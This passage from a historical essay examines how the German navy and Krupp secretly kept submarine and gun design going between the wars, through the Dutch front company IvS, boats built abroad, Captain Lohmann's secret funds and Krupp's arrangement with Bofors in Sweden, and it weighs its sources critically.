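| Germaniawerft, Kiel (Krupp) | 24 percent |
| AG Weser, Bremen | 24 percent |
| Vulcan | 24 percent |
| Mentor Bilanz, Berlin (German Navy) | 28 percent |

The navy therefore had the largest single holding but not a majority. If votes followed shares, it could win any vote with the support of one yard. Rössler calls AG Weser a Krupp yard too. If that is right, the two Krupp yards together held 48 percent and needed only one of the other two shareholders for a majority.

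Rössler gives no figure for the total capital and does not separate the price of the navy's shares from its subsidy for the Turkish boats. The company's value therefore cannot be calculated from the million marks.

The arrangement hid the navy behind two companies. The Dutch registration listed Blaupot ten Cate, and the shareholders behind him were three shipyards and Mentor Bilanz, which looked like a firm of auditors. From 1 September 1925 Spindler, who ran the navy's submarine desk, linked Mentor Bilanz to the naval staff. The navy disguised his desk as an office for anti-submarine questions. This arrangement let the navy tell the designers what it wanted without appearing as their client.

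### What the navy wanted

The navy's stated purpose for IvS was "to keep together an efficient German submarine office", according to the passage of the navy's secret history that the prosecutors read out. Work for foreign navies would keep the office in practice and up to date with technical developments. Admiral Behnke, who headed the navy in 1922, approved the company on that basis.

This account dates from 1937, two years after Germany openly resumed building submarines, and its author was not neutral. He was apparently the same Schuessler who had directed the navy's budget department until 1934 and managed its secret credits. According to the preface, which the prosecution read at the main Nuremberg trial in November 1945, the book was meant to draw attention to the services of men who had worked against the treaty "without being known in wide circles" (PHDN (1945)). A book with that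 aim was likely to make scattered projects look like a single plan.

An outline of another German naval history, in the collection of the Nuremberg Trials Project, has the same tendency. It dates preparations for a new submarine arm from 1920 and includes the dealings with Japan and Argentina among them. The events look more improvised. Blum took his idea to Krupp, which refused it. Japan bought existing plans, and Argentina's interest prompted the yards to combine. Until the end of 1921, the navy's role appears to have been mainly to give consent.

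The navy's intentions are easier to establish from 1922 on, because it acted on them. It asked the yards to work together, and in 1925 it paid a million marks towards submarines for Turkey. Since the navy would not get the boats, it was presumably paying for what their designers would learn. The payment is better evidence of its purpose than anything its officers wrote in 1937.

Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928, told his interrogators after the war that the navy had tried to fulfil the letter of the treaty while still making progress in naval development (PHDN). This would explain why the shipyards registered the company in the Netherlands, but it fits badly with the company's first three years in Kiel. Raeder was also a defendant, so he had good reason to emphasize compliance.

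### What Krupp wanted

For Krupp, the one piece of evidence from the time is a memorandum the firm wrote shortly before IvS was founded. In it, Krupp gave IvS's purpose as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences". According to the prosecutors, the memorandum also made clear that Krupp's connection with IvS was to remain strictly secret. It is more reliable than what Krupp's managers wrote under Hitler, because the firm had no audience to impress in 1922.

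The submarine company was a small part of a larger decision about what Krupp should make. In their report for 1937–38, the directors recalled that Allied inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 10,000 machines and other installations and more than 800,000 gauges and tools. The firm could have given up arms for good, relied on its coal mines and steelworks, and dismissed the workers it no longer needed. Against the advice of outside experts, it kept those workers and had them make peacetime goods.

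Krupp's directors wrote that they had chosen products that let workers maintain and improve their metalworking skills, even when these sold at a loss. The company began to make padlocks, milk cans, cash registers and locomotives. It covered the losses from its reserves and its coal and steel income, and paid no dividends. By this account, the purpose was to have men and workshops ready for later arms orders.

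Gustav Krupp, who ran the firm after marrying its heiress, took personal credit for the decision in an article he wrote in 1941. The company magazine printed it on 1 March 1942 under the title "Manager and Armament Worker". He wrote that the Allies had smashed the machines, but the men in the design offices and workshops remained, and the firm had to maintain their skill "by all means". He had wanted to keep Krupp as an arms plant "even if in camouflaged form" (translation from the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*). He had told only a small circle his real reasons because he expected that many people would not understand them.

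He was writing for his own workers while Germany was winning, and he boasted that the milk cans had fooled even the Allied inspectors. The article is also about guns, and it does not explain why Krupp entered the submarine company. It describes a firm determined from 1919 to stay in the arms business, which does not fit well with the refusal of Blum's proposal that July. Krupp may have thought it too risky to sell submarine plans when the treaty was about to take effect. It did keep the designers, which is consistent with the later account, but a yard hoping for any kind of shipbuilding order might have done the same.

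In July 1940 Krupp had given a similar history to the High Command of the German armed forces. The firm wrote that between 1918 and 1933 it had preserved its workers, workshops and experience of arms manufacture "without government orders" and at its own cost, losing several hundred million marks as a result. But it wrote this memorandum to justify higher prices for its products and so had reason to exaggerate its sacrifice. Both the sum and the claim to have acted alone therefore need independent support.

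A letter from Joseph Wirth, German chancellor in 1921 and 1922, contradicts part of Krupp's later claim that it had carried the burden alone. Wirth reminded Gustav Krupp that the government, on Wirth's initiative, had released "considerable means of the Reich" to preserve German arms technology. He also mentioned a 1921 letter from Otto Wiedfeldt, a Krupp director, about an assurance of ten years' government work for the firm. The trial transcript dates Wirth's letter to 1920, but this must be a slip, because he looked back in it on the years 1920 to 1923. Wirth too was claiming credit, and he named no amount. Even so, Krupp apparently had public money and a promise of work during those years.

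The prosecutors accepted that patriotism was only part of Krupp's motive and that the firm also wanted compensation for its losses. Keeping skilled men could serve both aims. If Germany rearmed, the firm that still had experienced designers would be the first to get orders.

AG Weser and Vulcan probably had plainer business reasons for joining. *Deutsche Werften in der Zwischenkriegszeit (1918–1939)* (Peters, 2009) describes the decade from 1924 as a time of crisis in which many German yards struggled to survive. Foreign submarine work offered them some income and a share in whatever followed. IvS also charged the navy high prices. Rössler thinks this may have been one reason why, when the navy wanted plans for a larger minelaying submarine in 1927, it gave the work to a new technical section at Mentor Bilanz under Schürer.

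## The submarines built abroad and the German fleet that followed, 1925–1935

In the ten years after Turkey's 1925 order, yards in the Netherlands, Finland, Spain and the Soviet Union began building submarines to IvS designs. In the table, UB III is a German coastal submarine of the First World War, UF and UG are German designs from 1917–18, and displacements are approximate surface figures in tonnes.

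| Boats | Customer | Yard | Dates | Displacement | Earlier design | Later German type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Birinci İnönü*, *İkinci İnönü* | Turkey | Fijenoord, Rotterdam | ordered 1925, in service 1928 | 507 | UB III | none directly |
| *Vetehinen*, *Vesihiisi*, *Iku-Turso* | Finland | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | ordered 1926–27, in service 1930–31 | 493 | UB III | Type VII (disputed) |
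| *Saukko* | Finland | Sandviken, Helsinki | begun 1928, in service 1930 | 114 | uncertain | none |
| E-1 | none at first; Turkey bought it in 1935 | Echevarrieta, Cádiz | agreed 1926, launched 1930, trials 1931 | 650 | UG | Type IA |
| CV 707, later *Vesikko* | IvS itself; Finland from 1936 | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | ordered 1930, launched 1933 | 254 | UF | Type II |
| S class | Soviet Union | Leningrad, then other yards | begun 1934, first in service 1936 | 840 | E-1 | none |

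Rössler counts seven Turkish boats, five Finnish, three Swedish and two Romanian, besides the Soviet class. The Turkish total presumably includes E-1. The German Navy took over one of the later Turkish boats in 1939.

### What the designers learned

The Turkish boats had the most conservative design. IvS kept most of the UB III design but added a second torpedo tube at the stern, using narrower tubes throughout to make room. IvS mainly gained practice in taking a submarine from drawings to delivery, since it also supplied advisers and engineers to the yards that built its boats.

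The three Finnish boats of the *Vetehinen* class were about the same size and could carry torpedoes as well as 20 mines in vertical shafts. Their ballast tanks were saddle tanks, mounted outside the pressure hull (the strong inner hull that keeps out the sea).

Finland wanted the much smaller *Saukko* for Lake Ladoga, where a treaty with Soviet Russia limited warships to 100 tonnes. The finished boat was about 14 tonnes over the limit. It could be dismantled into sections and moved by train. Its single diesel engine came from Germaniawerft, so this order also brought some work to Krupp's yard in Kiel.

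E-1 began with a German war plan. Early in 1926 the navy's command considered which submarines Germany should build if war broke out and the treaty limits fell away. It wanted types that yards could start at once and finish quickly, and in May it chose UF, UG and a wartime minelayer. But so few papers on UG survived that Germany could no longer build it from the files. The navy therefore hired IvS to design the type again and to test it by having a trial boat built in a friendly country.

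IvS changed the design several times, and the boat's displacement grew by about 100 cubic metres. E-1 had new torpedo tubes, meant to suppress the large air bubble that rose to the surface after each shot and gave away a submarine's position. Friedrich Schürer, who now ran the navy's secret design section in Berlin, watched a trial run off Spain on 24 June 1931.

From the autumn of 1929 Schürer worked on a smaller boat of about 250 tons, a type the navy considered especially important for rebuilding a submarine force. His sketches of 1930 strongly influenced CV 707, which IvS worked out in detail and had built in Turku. The design allowed a fully welded hull, which was stronger under pressure than a riveted one, leaked less oil and took less time to build. CV 707 could dive to 150 metres, more than twice the depth of earlier German submarines.

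Foreign orders kept the German designers in practice, but they also gave a good submarine to a future enemy, the Soviet Union, which gained the most boats from E-1. Soviet engineers inspected E-1 in Spain in 1932 and asked for improvements. The next year another group visited the IvS office in The Hague and the Bremen office of Deschimag, the shipbuilding group that included AG Weser. The drawings reached the Soviet Union at the end of 1933, and the first boats had German MAN diesels. Fritz Ebschner, an engineer who had worked on E-1's trials, also worked on those of the first Soviet boat. Soviet yards completed about 40 submarines of the class, while Germany built only two of the corresponding Type IA. The Soviet boats accounted for roughly a third of the tonnage that Soviet submarines sank in the Second World War.

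### How German crews got to sea

A shipbuilder normally runs a new submarine's trials before the customer accepts it. This suited the German Navy, because Germans could run the trials of IvS boats on company business. German crews also delivered the two Turkish boats to Istanbul.

E-1 and CV 707 gave the Germans far more time at sea because no foreign navy was waiting to take over either boat. E-1 was built without a firm order. Primo de Rivera's dictatorship had shown interest in one, but the Spanish Republic, established in 1931, preferred other foreign designs. The shipyard's owner, Horacio Echevarrieta, was then jailed over his links to the uprising of October 1934, and the boat went to Turkey in 1935.

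The arrangement for CV 707 was more careful. The Dutch company IvS ordered the boat from Crichton-Vulcan in October 1930, officially as a commercial prototype. The Finnish government gave permission, and the German Navy paid. The agreement did not mention Germany. It allowed a sale only to a member of the League of Nations that had the right to own submarines, and gave Finland the first option to buy until 1937. These terms gave a neutral government formal control over who bought the boat, but Germans tested it in the islands off Turku in 1933 and 1934, before Finland took it over.

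Karl Bartenbach, the former submarine commander who had advised Argentina, oversaw this work as naval expert to the Finnish Defence Forces. He had retired from the German Navy but secretly acted as its liaison officer while supervising the building of Finland's own submarines. His advice to a foreign navy was close to the kind of work that Germany had promised in Article 179 to prevent.

Finland's own boats may have served the same purpose. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, German submariners trained on *Vetehinen*-class boats in the early 1930s under a secret agreement between the two governments. This would have been a larger favour than permission to test a private prototype, and the claim needs confirmation from Finnish records. The outline of a planned German naval history, read out at Nuremberg and reproduced by PHDN, lists the training of submarine personnel in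 Spain and Finland but does not name the boats.

A whole force could not have trained on these few submarines. CV 707 had a crew of 16, so twelve boats of its size would have needed nearly 200 men. The navy opened a submarine school in Germany, disguised as an anti-submarine school, in 1932 according to the outline and in 1933 according to Rössler. Most of the first crews probably trained there, while the boats abroad gave a smaller group of officers and engineers the experience to teach them.

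### Captain Lohmann's funds

Captain Walter Lohmann provided the money for much of this. He was a logistics officer whose father had been a director of the shipping line North German Lloyd. He took command of the navy's Sea Transport Division in October 1920, and early in 1923 he also received control of the navy's "black" funds, kept for secret purposes. Admiral Behnke, the navy's commander, trusted him completely.

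The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an article based on captured naval papers and German cabinet records, puts Lohmann's funds at close to $30 million. At least $25 million came from the sale of warships and submarines that Germany had scrapped on Allied orders in 1919 and 1920. If that is right, the Allies' disarmament measures paid for much of the later evasion. About $2.5 million was the navy's share of special funds that the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr. Lohmann obtained the remaining $2.25 million or so from smaller sources.

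Hardly anyone checked how Lohmann spent the money. A single inspector, whom Lohmann had chosen, audited the accounts but had no authority to question whether a project made sense. Most payments went through the Berliner Bankverein, a private bank in which Lohmann bought a controlling interest in March 1925. His superiors had agreed to most of the projects at the outset, but he started some without telling even the head of the navy.

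IvS was one of his cheaper projects. The million reichsmarks he contributed to the Turkish order were worth about $240,000 at the time, less than one percent of the funds. He also paid subsidies to the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, had motor torpedo boats built in secret, and supported a flying service that trained about a dozen young naval officers a year.

In 1926 Lohmann and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for Echevarrieta's yard to build E-1. Rössler writes that working with Echevarrieta was very expensive, though he gives no total. The navy was paying for a prototype and for training German technicians, and did not expect to own the boat.

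By then Lohmann was trying to refill the funds through business. He invested in a scheme to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice and in another to make motor fuel from potatoes. A company meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes had gone bankrupt by mid-1927. Its fast refrigerator ships were supposed to double as troop transports in wartime.

Lohmann's largest mistake was funding Phoebus, a film company. He wanted it to make patriotic films, and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying in countries where Germany could not have a naval attaché. Between 1924 and 1927 he gave it more than $2.5 million, over ten times what he spent on the Turkish submarines. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants, and signed two loan guarantees in the name of the German state without informing them.

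### The scandal and the new offices

Lohmann's dealings with the film company Phoebus exposed him. Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, noticed that the company kept operating despite heavy losses. A former director with a grudge told Wenkel about the loans, and he published the story on 8 and 9 August 1927 after checking it independently. He thought the navy was using public money to support right-wing propaganda. He did not know about the submarines, but his story mentioned the Berliner Bankverein. According to the CIA article, anyone who had followed up this connection could have uncovered most of Lohmann's work.

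The government contained the scandal by suspending Lohmann, putting pressure on the newspaper and speaking privately to party leaders. When the Reichstag had to vote money to repay the Phoebus loans, the cabinet announced beforehand that the defence minister, Otto Gessler, and the navy's commander, Admiral Zenker, would resign. Only one deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, accused Lohmann of breaking the treaty. He correctly told the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plan to attack the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German press ignored him.

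Lohmann escaped a court martial, which might have revealed the secret work. Investigators found that he had taken nothing for himself, and the navy retired him on a reduced pension. He died in Rome in 1930. A press report from that year in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, put the cost of his activities at about £1 million, or nearly $5 million. This is far below the $30 million in the CIA's article, perhaps because the public still knew only about the commercial losses.

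The scandal brought the secret programme under closer government control. The cabinet set up a commission to approve every secret military project. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. In the navy, an ordinary budget officer now managed the secret money and could not start projects of his own.

The headings of the planned naval history, which PHDN reproduces, show the same change. According to them, the navy worked "behind the back of the Reich Government" before the Lohmann case, but from 1928 it had the government's "tacit approval" and hid the work only from the legislature. The earlier heading probably exaggerates the navy's independence, since Gessler, a member of the cabinet, had let Lohmann spend as he chose. But after 1928 the foreign submarine work is hard to describe as the private venture of a few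 officers or firms.

It is less clear whether spending rose. The CIA article gives figures of $1.7 million for illegal operations in 1928 and $5.25 million in 1933, and calls this a considerably larger scale than under Lohmann. But if Lohmann had $30 million from 1923 to 1927, that would average about $6 million a year, more than in 1933. Either much of his money went on things the article does not count as illegal operations, such as films and bacon, or the figure for his funds is too high.

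The navy's front companies changed more than the people who ran them. The navy closed Lohmann's division and TEBEG, the procurement front he had financed. In the autumn of 1927 it placed Mentor Bilanz, its shareholder in IvS, under the weapons department and put Hans Schottky, a former submarine officer, in charge. It dissolved Mentor Bilanz too in April 1928, although the scandal had not implicated the company. Schottky and Schürer continued the same work, and that autumn they became the heads of a new front company, the Ingenieurbüro für Wirtschaft und Technik ("engineering office for business and technology"), or IGEWIT. It occupied one floor of a Berlin office building, alongside a property company, an agency for adding machines, a lawyer and an auditor.

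Schottky ran IGEWIT's military section and Schürer its design section. In the summer of 1929 Schottky also took over the navy's submarine desk from Arno Spindler. IGEWIT organised secret training and trials, especially in Finland, and planned the new German submarine force. Work on E-1 also continued under the new paymaster. The Berlin designers spent most of their time on the boat from the autumn of 1927, when the scandal was at its height, and the yard in Cádiz built it in 1929 and 1930. Exposure had ended Lohmann's career and several bad investments, but the submarine work continued under more careful management.

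### Preparing the first boats, 1933–1935

After Hitler came to power in January 1933, the navy needed less help from abroad. According to Schuessler's secret naval history of 1937, the new government did away with the body that supervised secret spending and left only the audit office to check the accounts. It also gave the navy much more money, some of it from credits meant to create jobs. The navy had 25,000 men in 1934, though the treaty limited it to 15,000.

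The design work moved home in stages, which Rössler dates closely:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 1934 | Deutsche Werke in Kiel sets up an office to prepare workshop drawings for Type II; IvS has a draft of Type VII |
| Autumn 1934 | Bartenbach returns from Finland to head an organisation covering IGEWIT, the submarine school, building supervision and trials |
| October 1934 | Germaniawerft opens a new submarine design office, staffed largely from IvS |
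| Late 1934 | IvS opens a branch at AG Weser in Bremen to prepare the two Type IA boats |
| 12 December 1934 | The navy decides to give up its shares in IvS |
| 16 March 1935 | The navy's official connection with IvS ends |

The navy gave two-thirds of its shares to Deschimag and one-third to Germaniawerft. It wanted to cut the connection because the *New York Times* had reported how closely IvS worked with the German Navy, and the publicity was hurting the company's business. The date chosen for the official break was also the day Hitler brought back conscription. This may have been a coincidence, as the navy had fixed the date three months earlier. From then on, designers were to work on Germany's own submarines only in Germany.

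The yards had meanwhile been making submarine parts. At the Nuremberg trial in May 1946, the British prosecutor showed Admiral Raeder a 1944 lecture by Thiele, an official in the navy's budget department. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, Thiele said that the navy had submarines made in separate parts to keep outsiders from noticing, and stored the parts in sheds until Germany declared itself free to rearm. Raeder confirmed this and added that the navy had also had parts made abroad, which it brought in and assembled only at the beginning of 1935.

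Raeder did not say which parts came from abroad, who made them or how many boats they supplied. He also claimed that assembly began when a naval agreement with Britain was already certain. That agreement came only in June 1935, and Deutsche Werke had been preparing drawings since early 1934. The decision to make the parts therefore cannot have depended on diplomacy, although the order to assemble them may have.

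Last Stand on Zombie Island, a hobby blog on naval history, dates the formal order for U 1, the first of the new boats, to 2 February 1935. If that date is right, the navy ordered the boat six weeks before the March proclamation and received it less than five months after the order. A yard could hardly have built it that fast from raw steel, but could have assembled it from finished parts already stored in a shed.

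Prosecutors at the Krupp trial read out a passage from the navy's secret history that gives the rest of the timetable (the Nuremberg Trials Project has the transcript). After the first boat on 29 June 1935, others followed about every eight days, so that twelve were in service with trained crews by 1 October. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since eleven more boats in 94 days is one every eight and a half days. The transcript gives eighteen boats at the time German troops occupied the demilitarised Rhineland, which it dates to 7 March 1937. The occupation took place in March 1936, so the year is a mistake in either the history or the transcript.

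Seventeen of those eighteen boats had finished their trials and, according to the history, could have operated "without difficulties" along the French coast as far as the Gironde estuary, near Bordeaux. That seems exaggerated. The Gironde is roughly 800 nautical miles by sea from Germany's North Sea ports, and CV 707 could travel only 1,350 nautical miles at 8 knots, so a boat with that range would have run out of fuel on the way home. The improved version that the yards built from U 7 onward may have had a longer range, but a small submarine operating at its limit would have had little time to look for targets.

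### How much the foreign work contributed

The history calls this rapid start "astonishing", and the prosecutors concluded that Hitler was deeply indebted to Krupp and IvS. The navy wanted to honour its own men, and the prosecutors wanted to convict Krupp's managers of helping to prepare a war, so both had reason to exaggerate the contribution. The dates of the boats are probably right, because an officer writing for the navy in 1937 could easily have looked them up and his readers would have noticed an error. His explanation of the speed is more doubtful.

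The first boat followed the proclamation by three and a half months, mainly because workshop drawings and stored parts were ready. Most of that preparation took place in Germany in 1934 and early 1935, so the short interval is by itself weak evidence of what IvS contributed. The contribution of the foreign work depends on whether the German yards would have had a tested design to prepare without it.

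Germany probably would not have built the Type II as it did without the earlier work abroad. The first six boats, U 1 to U 6, were almost identical to CV 707, which Rössler calls the prototype of the type, and Germany went on to build 44 more boats of improved versions. Schürer's office in Berlin deserves part of the credit, since it drew the early sketches and could have continued without a Dutch company. But the navy also needed to dive a boat to 150 metres and find out how a welded hull behaved at sea. That required a yard and waters outside Germany, and IvS provided both under a commercial name.

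E-1 led just as directly to Type IA, but Germany built only two boats of that type, U 25 and U 26. E-1 may have mattered more for Type VII, the main German submarine of the Second World War, with more than 700 completed. Rössler writes that the designers started from UF and gave Type VII many features of UG, the design that IvS had reconstructed and tested as E-1. He does not say which features they took from the old design and which from the trials in Spain.

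Popular accounts more often name *Vetehinen* as the ancestor of Type VII. Both were medium-sized boats with saddle tanks. But Type VIIC, the most common wartime version, displaced 769 tonnes on the surface against *Vetehinen*'s 493, had about three times the engine power and was five knots faster. Rössler also traces Type VII to UF and UG, not to the Finnish boats. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that the same designers worked on both, drawing on the same First World War experience. If so, *Vetehinen* contributed practice and perhaps trained crews to the later boat, but not its design.

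The designers were probably the most valuable result. IvS had about ten people when it moved to The Hague in 1925. The new office at Germaniawerft, which did most of the detailed work on Type VII, opened with at least six people from IvS. Twelve more worked in the Bremen branch on Type IA and later on Types VII and IX. A decade of foreign orders had thus roughly doubled the number of experienced submarine designers available to the navy and kept the older ones from leaving for other work.

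Historians do not seem to have an agreed estimate of how long Germany would have needed without IvS, but the dates of the boats allow a rough one. CV 707 took about four years from Schürer's first work on the type to its trials. E-1 took five years, though money troubles and the Lohmann affair slowed it. The two Turkish boats, built to an old design, took about two years from order to launch. The German navy had been faster still with its full wartime staff, ordering three large submarine cruisers in August 1916 and receiving the first in March 1918, after 20 months.

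If the navy had started early in 1933, when Hitler's government was ready to pay, with only its surviving papers to work from, it might have had a copy of a 1918 coastal submarine by 1935. That would have been hardly later than U 1, but the boat would have been outdated. A modern one, built at the pace of CV 707, would have been ready around the beginning of 1937. By this estimate, IvS saved the navy about a year and a half on its first modern submarines. The saving could have been smaller, because a government in a hurry would have spent more than the navy could in 1930. It could also have been over three years, if the navy had not dared to start until after the proclamation of March 1935. The estimate also assumes that Techel, Seligmann and the others would still have been available, but without IvS some of them would have retired or moved to other trades.

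Despite an early start in design, Germany did not have a large submarine fleet by September 1939. Raeder testified that Germany began the war with, he thought, 26 submarines able to operate in the Atlantic, plus a number of smaller ones. He was speaking from memory and defending himself against the charge that he had built too many. The prosecutor confronted him with Admiral Assmann's statement that about 55 submarines could have been provided up to 1938 but 118 were "ready or ordered". Raeder replied that the higher figure probably included boats the navy budgeted for only after Britain accepted a larger German submarine fleet at the end of 1938. Raeder's count is compatible with Assmann's if most of the 118 were still on order.

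Raeder also said that by 1938 Germany had not built up to the 45 percent of British submarine tonnage that the 1935 agreement allowed. If he was right, something other than design was limiting construction by then, because legal permission and tested designs had been available for three years. The cause may have been a shortage of steel and shipyard space or a preference for large surface ships. IvS helped the navy most in 1935, when it supplied a small coastal submarine that German yards could build quickly. It had much less influence on how many ocean-going boats they built afterwards.

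## Krupp's gun work at Bofors in Sweden, 1919–1935

To stay in practice, Krupp's gun designers needed special steel, heavy machine tools and somewhere to fire their guns, as well as a drawing office like IvS. Allied inspectors had supervised the destruction of Krupp's firing ranges at Essen and Meppen. Krupp therefore made an agreement with Bofors, a Swedish firm that already made guns.

Bofors was an established arms maker, not a company set up as a cover for German work. According to Project Runeberg's *Iron and Steel in Sweden*, an industry survey from 1920, it was the only Swedish steelworks that produced munitions. It made shells, armour plate and guns with bores up to 30.5 cm wide, and it already had a 57 mm anti-aircraft gun. It cast its gun steel without forging it, adding nickel and some chromium for toughness. The survey's comparison of these guns with the best in the world reads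 like advertising, but its list of products is probably reliable.

Krupp had a particular reason to take gun work abroad. Under Article 168, the Allies licensed it to make only guns larger than 17 cm at Essen. They assigned smaller guns to Rheinmetall in Düsseldorf, and ammunition and other weapons to other firms. The German government accepted these lists on 15 July 1921. Most field and anti-aircraft guns are smaller than 17 cm, so Krupp could not lawfully make in Germany the guns an army needs most.

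### What the two firms exchanged

The fullest account of the agreement comes from a history that Krupp's artillery department compiled in 1943. Prosecutors read parts of it at the Krupp trial in December 1947, and the Nuremberg Trials Project has the transcript. According to the history, Krupp gave Bofors information about making certain steels, especially gun steel. It also signed a licence agreement that let Bofors copy some Krupp gun designs, except for any that the German government classed as secret. This exception suggests that Krupp expected the government to be interested in what went to Sweden.

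In return, Bofors promised to admit Krupp's employees to its works at any time and give them any information they wanted. It also took over several Krupp contracts to supply guns to the Netherlands and Denmark, which Article 170 prevented Krupp from filling in Germany. These may have included the 15 cm guns that Bofors made for *Java* and *Sumatra*, the Dutch cruisers that Krupp's Kiel yard had designed, but the passages read in court contain no ship names.

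Krupp told the German Defence Ministry what it learned from designing and testing these guns. It also brought German officers to Bofors several times to inspect guns and ammunition and watch firing tests. In some of these tests, Bofors fired experimental ammunition for armoured vehicles. Karl Pfirsch, a Krupp employee who was later a defendant at Nuremberg, went to Sweden in connection with the arrangement.

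Like the submarine design work in The Hague, most of Krupp's work at Bofors fell outside the wording of the treaty. The officers' visits came closest to a breach, but a few officers watching a test were hardly the kind of military mission that Article 179 barred.

Krupp's designers wrote that the relationship with Bofors had benefited the German army's artillery. They had reason to exaggerate, since they were writing about their own department during the war, and the extracts do not specify which guns benefited. Their claim has some support from the time. General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, spent five days in the Ruhr in November 1925, mainly to see Gustav Krupp and his works. He noted Krupp's readiness to help the military "in order to gain experience" in designing arms, and he learned of the firm's close relations with Bofors. If this was news to him, the results from Sweden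 had probably made little impression on the army's leaders by then.

### The secret agreement with the army

Krupp also designed guns for the army inside Germany. On 25 January 1922 it reached a gentlemen's agreement with the Defence Ministry, because a formal contract was politically too risky. The ministry would draw on Krupp's experience with ammunition, vehicles and guns of 17 cm and below, and would share its own experience in return. The Allies had barred Krupp from making guns of those calibres.

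Krupp dissolved its artillery design department in 1919 but kept much of its staff employed on other work. After the 1922 agreement, these designers began working systematically with army artillery officers. When French troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Krupp moved the work to Spandau, near Berlin. On 1 July 1925, Krupp and the army's weapons inspectorate opened a design office in Berlin under the name Koch and Kienzle. On the same day, the navy founded its own front company in Berlin, Mentor Bilanz. The shared date may be a coincidence, but the army and navy were clearly both using front companies.

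Koch and Kienzle handled at least half a dozen important artillery projects before it closed at the end of 1927. Its designers returned to Essen, where Krupp had re-established the old department. By then the French troops had left the Ruhr and the Allied inspectors had left Krupp's works. The designers then worked on self-propelled guns and tank guns, and on more general problems such as barrels, breech blocks and gun carriages.

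Article 168 applied to these designers' office in Germany, so they ran a legal risk that Krupp's staff in Sweden did not. The false name protected Koch and Kienzle from discovery but did not make its work lawful. In January 1927 the Defence Ministry's own legal division wrote that the treaty was also a German law, and so bound people inside the country. It warned that ministers who helped prepare to mobilise a larger army than the treaty allowed could face trial before the State Court.

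Krupp's work in Germany also casts doubt on the firm's later claim to have preserved its arms experience until 1933 without government orders. In February 1928 Pfirsch was negotiating with the Army Ordnance Office over prices for developing self-propelled gun carriages. This suggests that the army was paying, or about to pay, for at least some of the designs, but it does not show how much of the cost Krupp bore.

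Bofors was probably less important to Krupp's guns than foreign yards were to the submarines. The prosecutors said guns were easier than submarines to design and test in secret. Krupp's designers could work in Berlin under a false name and, after 1927, in Essen. Making and firing complete guns was harder to hide, but in Sweden they could have guns made for paying customers and fire them openly.

### Which guns came out of it

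The best-documented results are the guns for the Netherlands and Denmark. They kept a Krupp design, or at least Krupp's experience, in use while the firm could not lawfully export from Essen. The extracts give neither the number of guns nor their calibres, so it is hard to judge how much new design work they involved. Krupp's engineers would have learned less from finishing guns the firm had already designed than from developing a new type.

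Many popular accounts credit the Bofors arrangement with a much more famous weapon, the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun that German forces also used against tanks in the Second World War. In the usual version, a Krupp team designed the gun in Sweden in the late 1920s and brought the plans back to Essen in about 1931. The prosecutors did not mention the gun in their opening account of Bofors, although it would have been an effective example. Their omission is only weak evidence against the story, because the history they quoted dealt with army guns, and the German air force took over anti-aircraft artillery in 1935.

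The dates are a better reason to doubt that Krupp's engineers designed the later 88 mm gun at Bofors. Krupp had a working design department in Essen again by the end of 1927, so its engineers did not need to be in Sweden to design a new gun. According to the history, Krupp's staff returned from Bofors in 1935, not 1931, though some may have gone home earlier. The calibre was not new either, since Krupp had made 88 mm anti-aircraft guns during the First World War. Engineers who had worked on anti-aircraft guns at Bofors could plausibly have used that experience in the later gun, but a historian would need dated drawings or trial reports from Bofors to show that they designed it there.

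Bofors developed its 40 mm gun, a light anti-aircraft gun that many countries used in the Second World War, for the Swedish navy from 1928. Some accounts credit Krupp with the design because its staff had access to the works at the time. But Bofors was already making a 57 mm anti-aircraft gun by 1920, before Krupp's help could have had much effect. Krupp's knowledge of steel may have improved the barrels of later Bofors guns, but that alone would not make the 40 mm gun a Krupp design.

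### Krupp's shares and the 1916 law

Krupp also owned a large block of Bofors shares. Time's *World War*, a magazine report on Sweden's position in the war, says Krupp held one-third of the company through dummy companies. The one usually named is AB Boforsintressenter, which was registered in Sweden. The Swedish foreign minister, Rickard Sandler, told parliament on 3 April 1935 that Krupp owned a very substantial part of Bofors (Riksdag, 1935). He gave no percentage, so his statement is consistent with the one-third figure but does not confirm it.

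A one-third stake was well above what foreigners could openly own in many large Swedish companies. A law of 30 May 1916 restricted the acquisition of land, mines and shares in certain companies. It limited foreign ownership only in companies, arms firms included, that had put a particular clause into their articles of association. Eliel Löfgren, a lawyer and former foreign minister, told parliament that foreigners could hold no more than one-fifth of the capital in such companies, and that these were the large ones. Bofors was therefore probably among them.

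If Bofors had the clause and Time's figure is right, Krupp could have owned 20 percent in its own name but needed a Swedish holder for the other 13 percent or so. A company registered in Sweden could be that holder, because the share register would show a Swedish owner. The Swedes called such a holder a *bulvan*, or straw man. Mentor Bilanz did much the same for the German Navy in IvS.

The shares did not give Krupp a majority, and Bofors kept a Swedish management. The licence put Krupp's designs to use at Bofors, and the promise of access let Krupp's engineers see what happened there, but neither required Krupp to own shares. The holding presumably gave Krupp dividends and some protection against a change of policy by Bofors. It also made it harder for a competitor to take Krupp's place. Sandler had received reports that rival foreign arms makers were trying to gain influence over Bofors,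 and he feared that the shares would pass back and forth between Krupp and its French rival Schneider.

### What the Swedish government knew and gained

The Swedish government seems to have learned of the holding late. In November 1932 it appointed three experts to study state control of the arms industry. Sandler said they had obtained the facts about foreign shareholdings only with difficulty. Ture Nerman, a socialist member, recalled that the press had earlier denied the link between Krupp and Bofors. By the time the committee reported in March 1934, it had established that Krupp was a major shareholder in Bofors. It had also found that Germans held about two-thirds of Landsverk, another arms maker, and that the aircraft firm Flygindustri was a branch of the German company Junkers.

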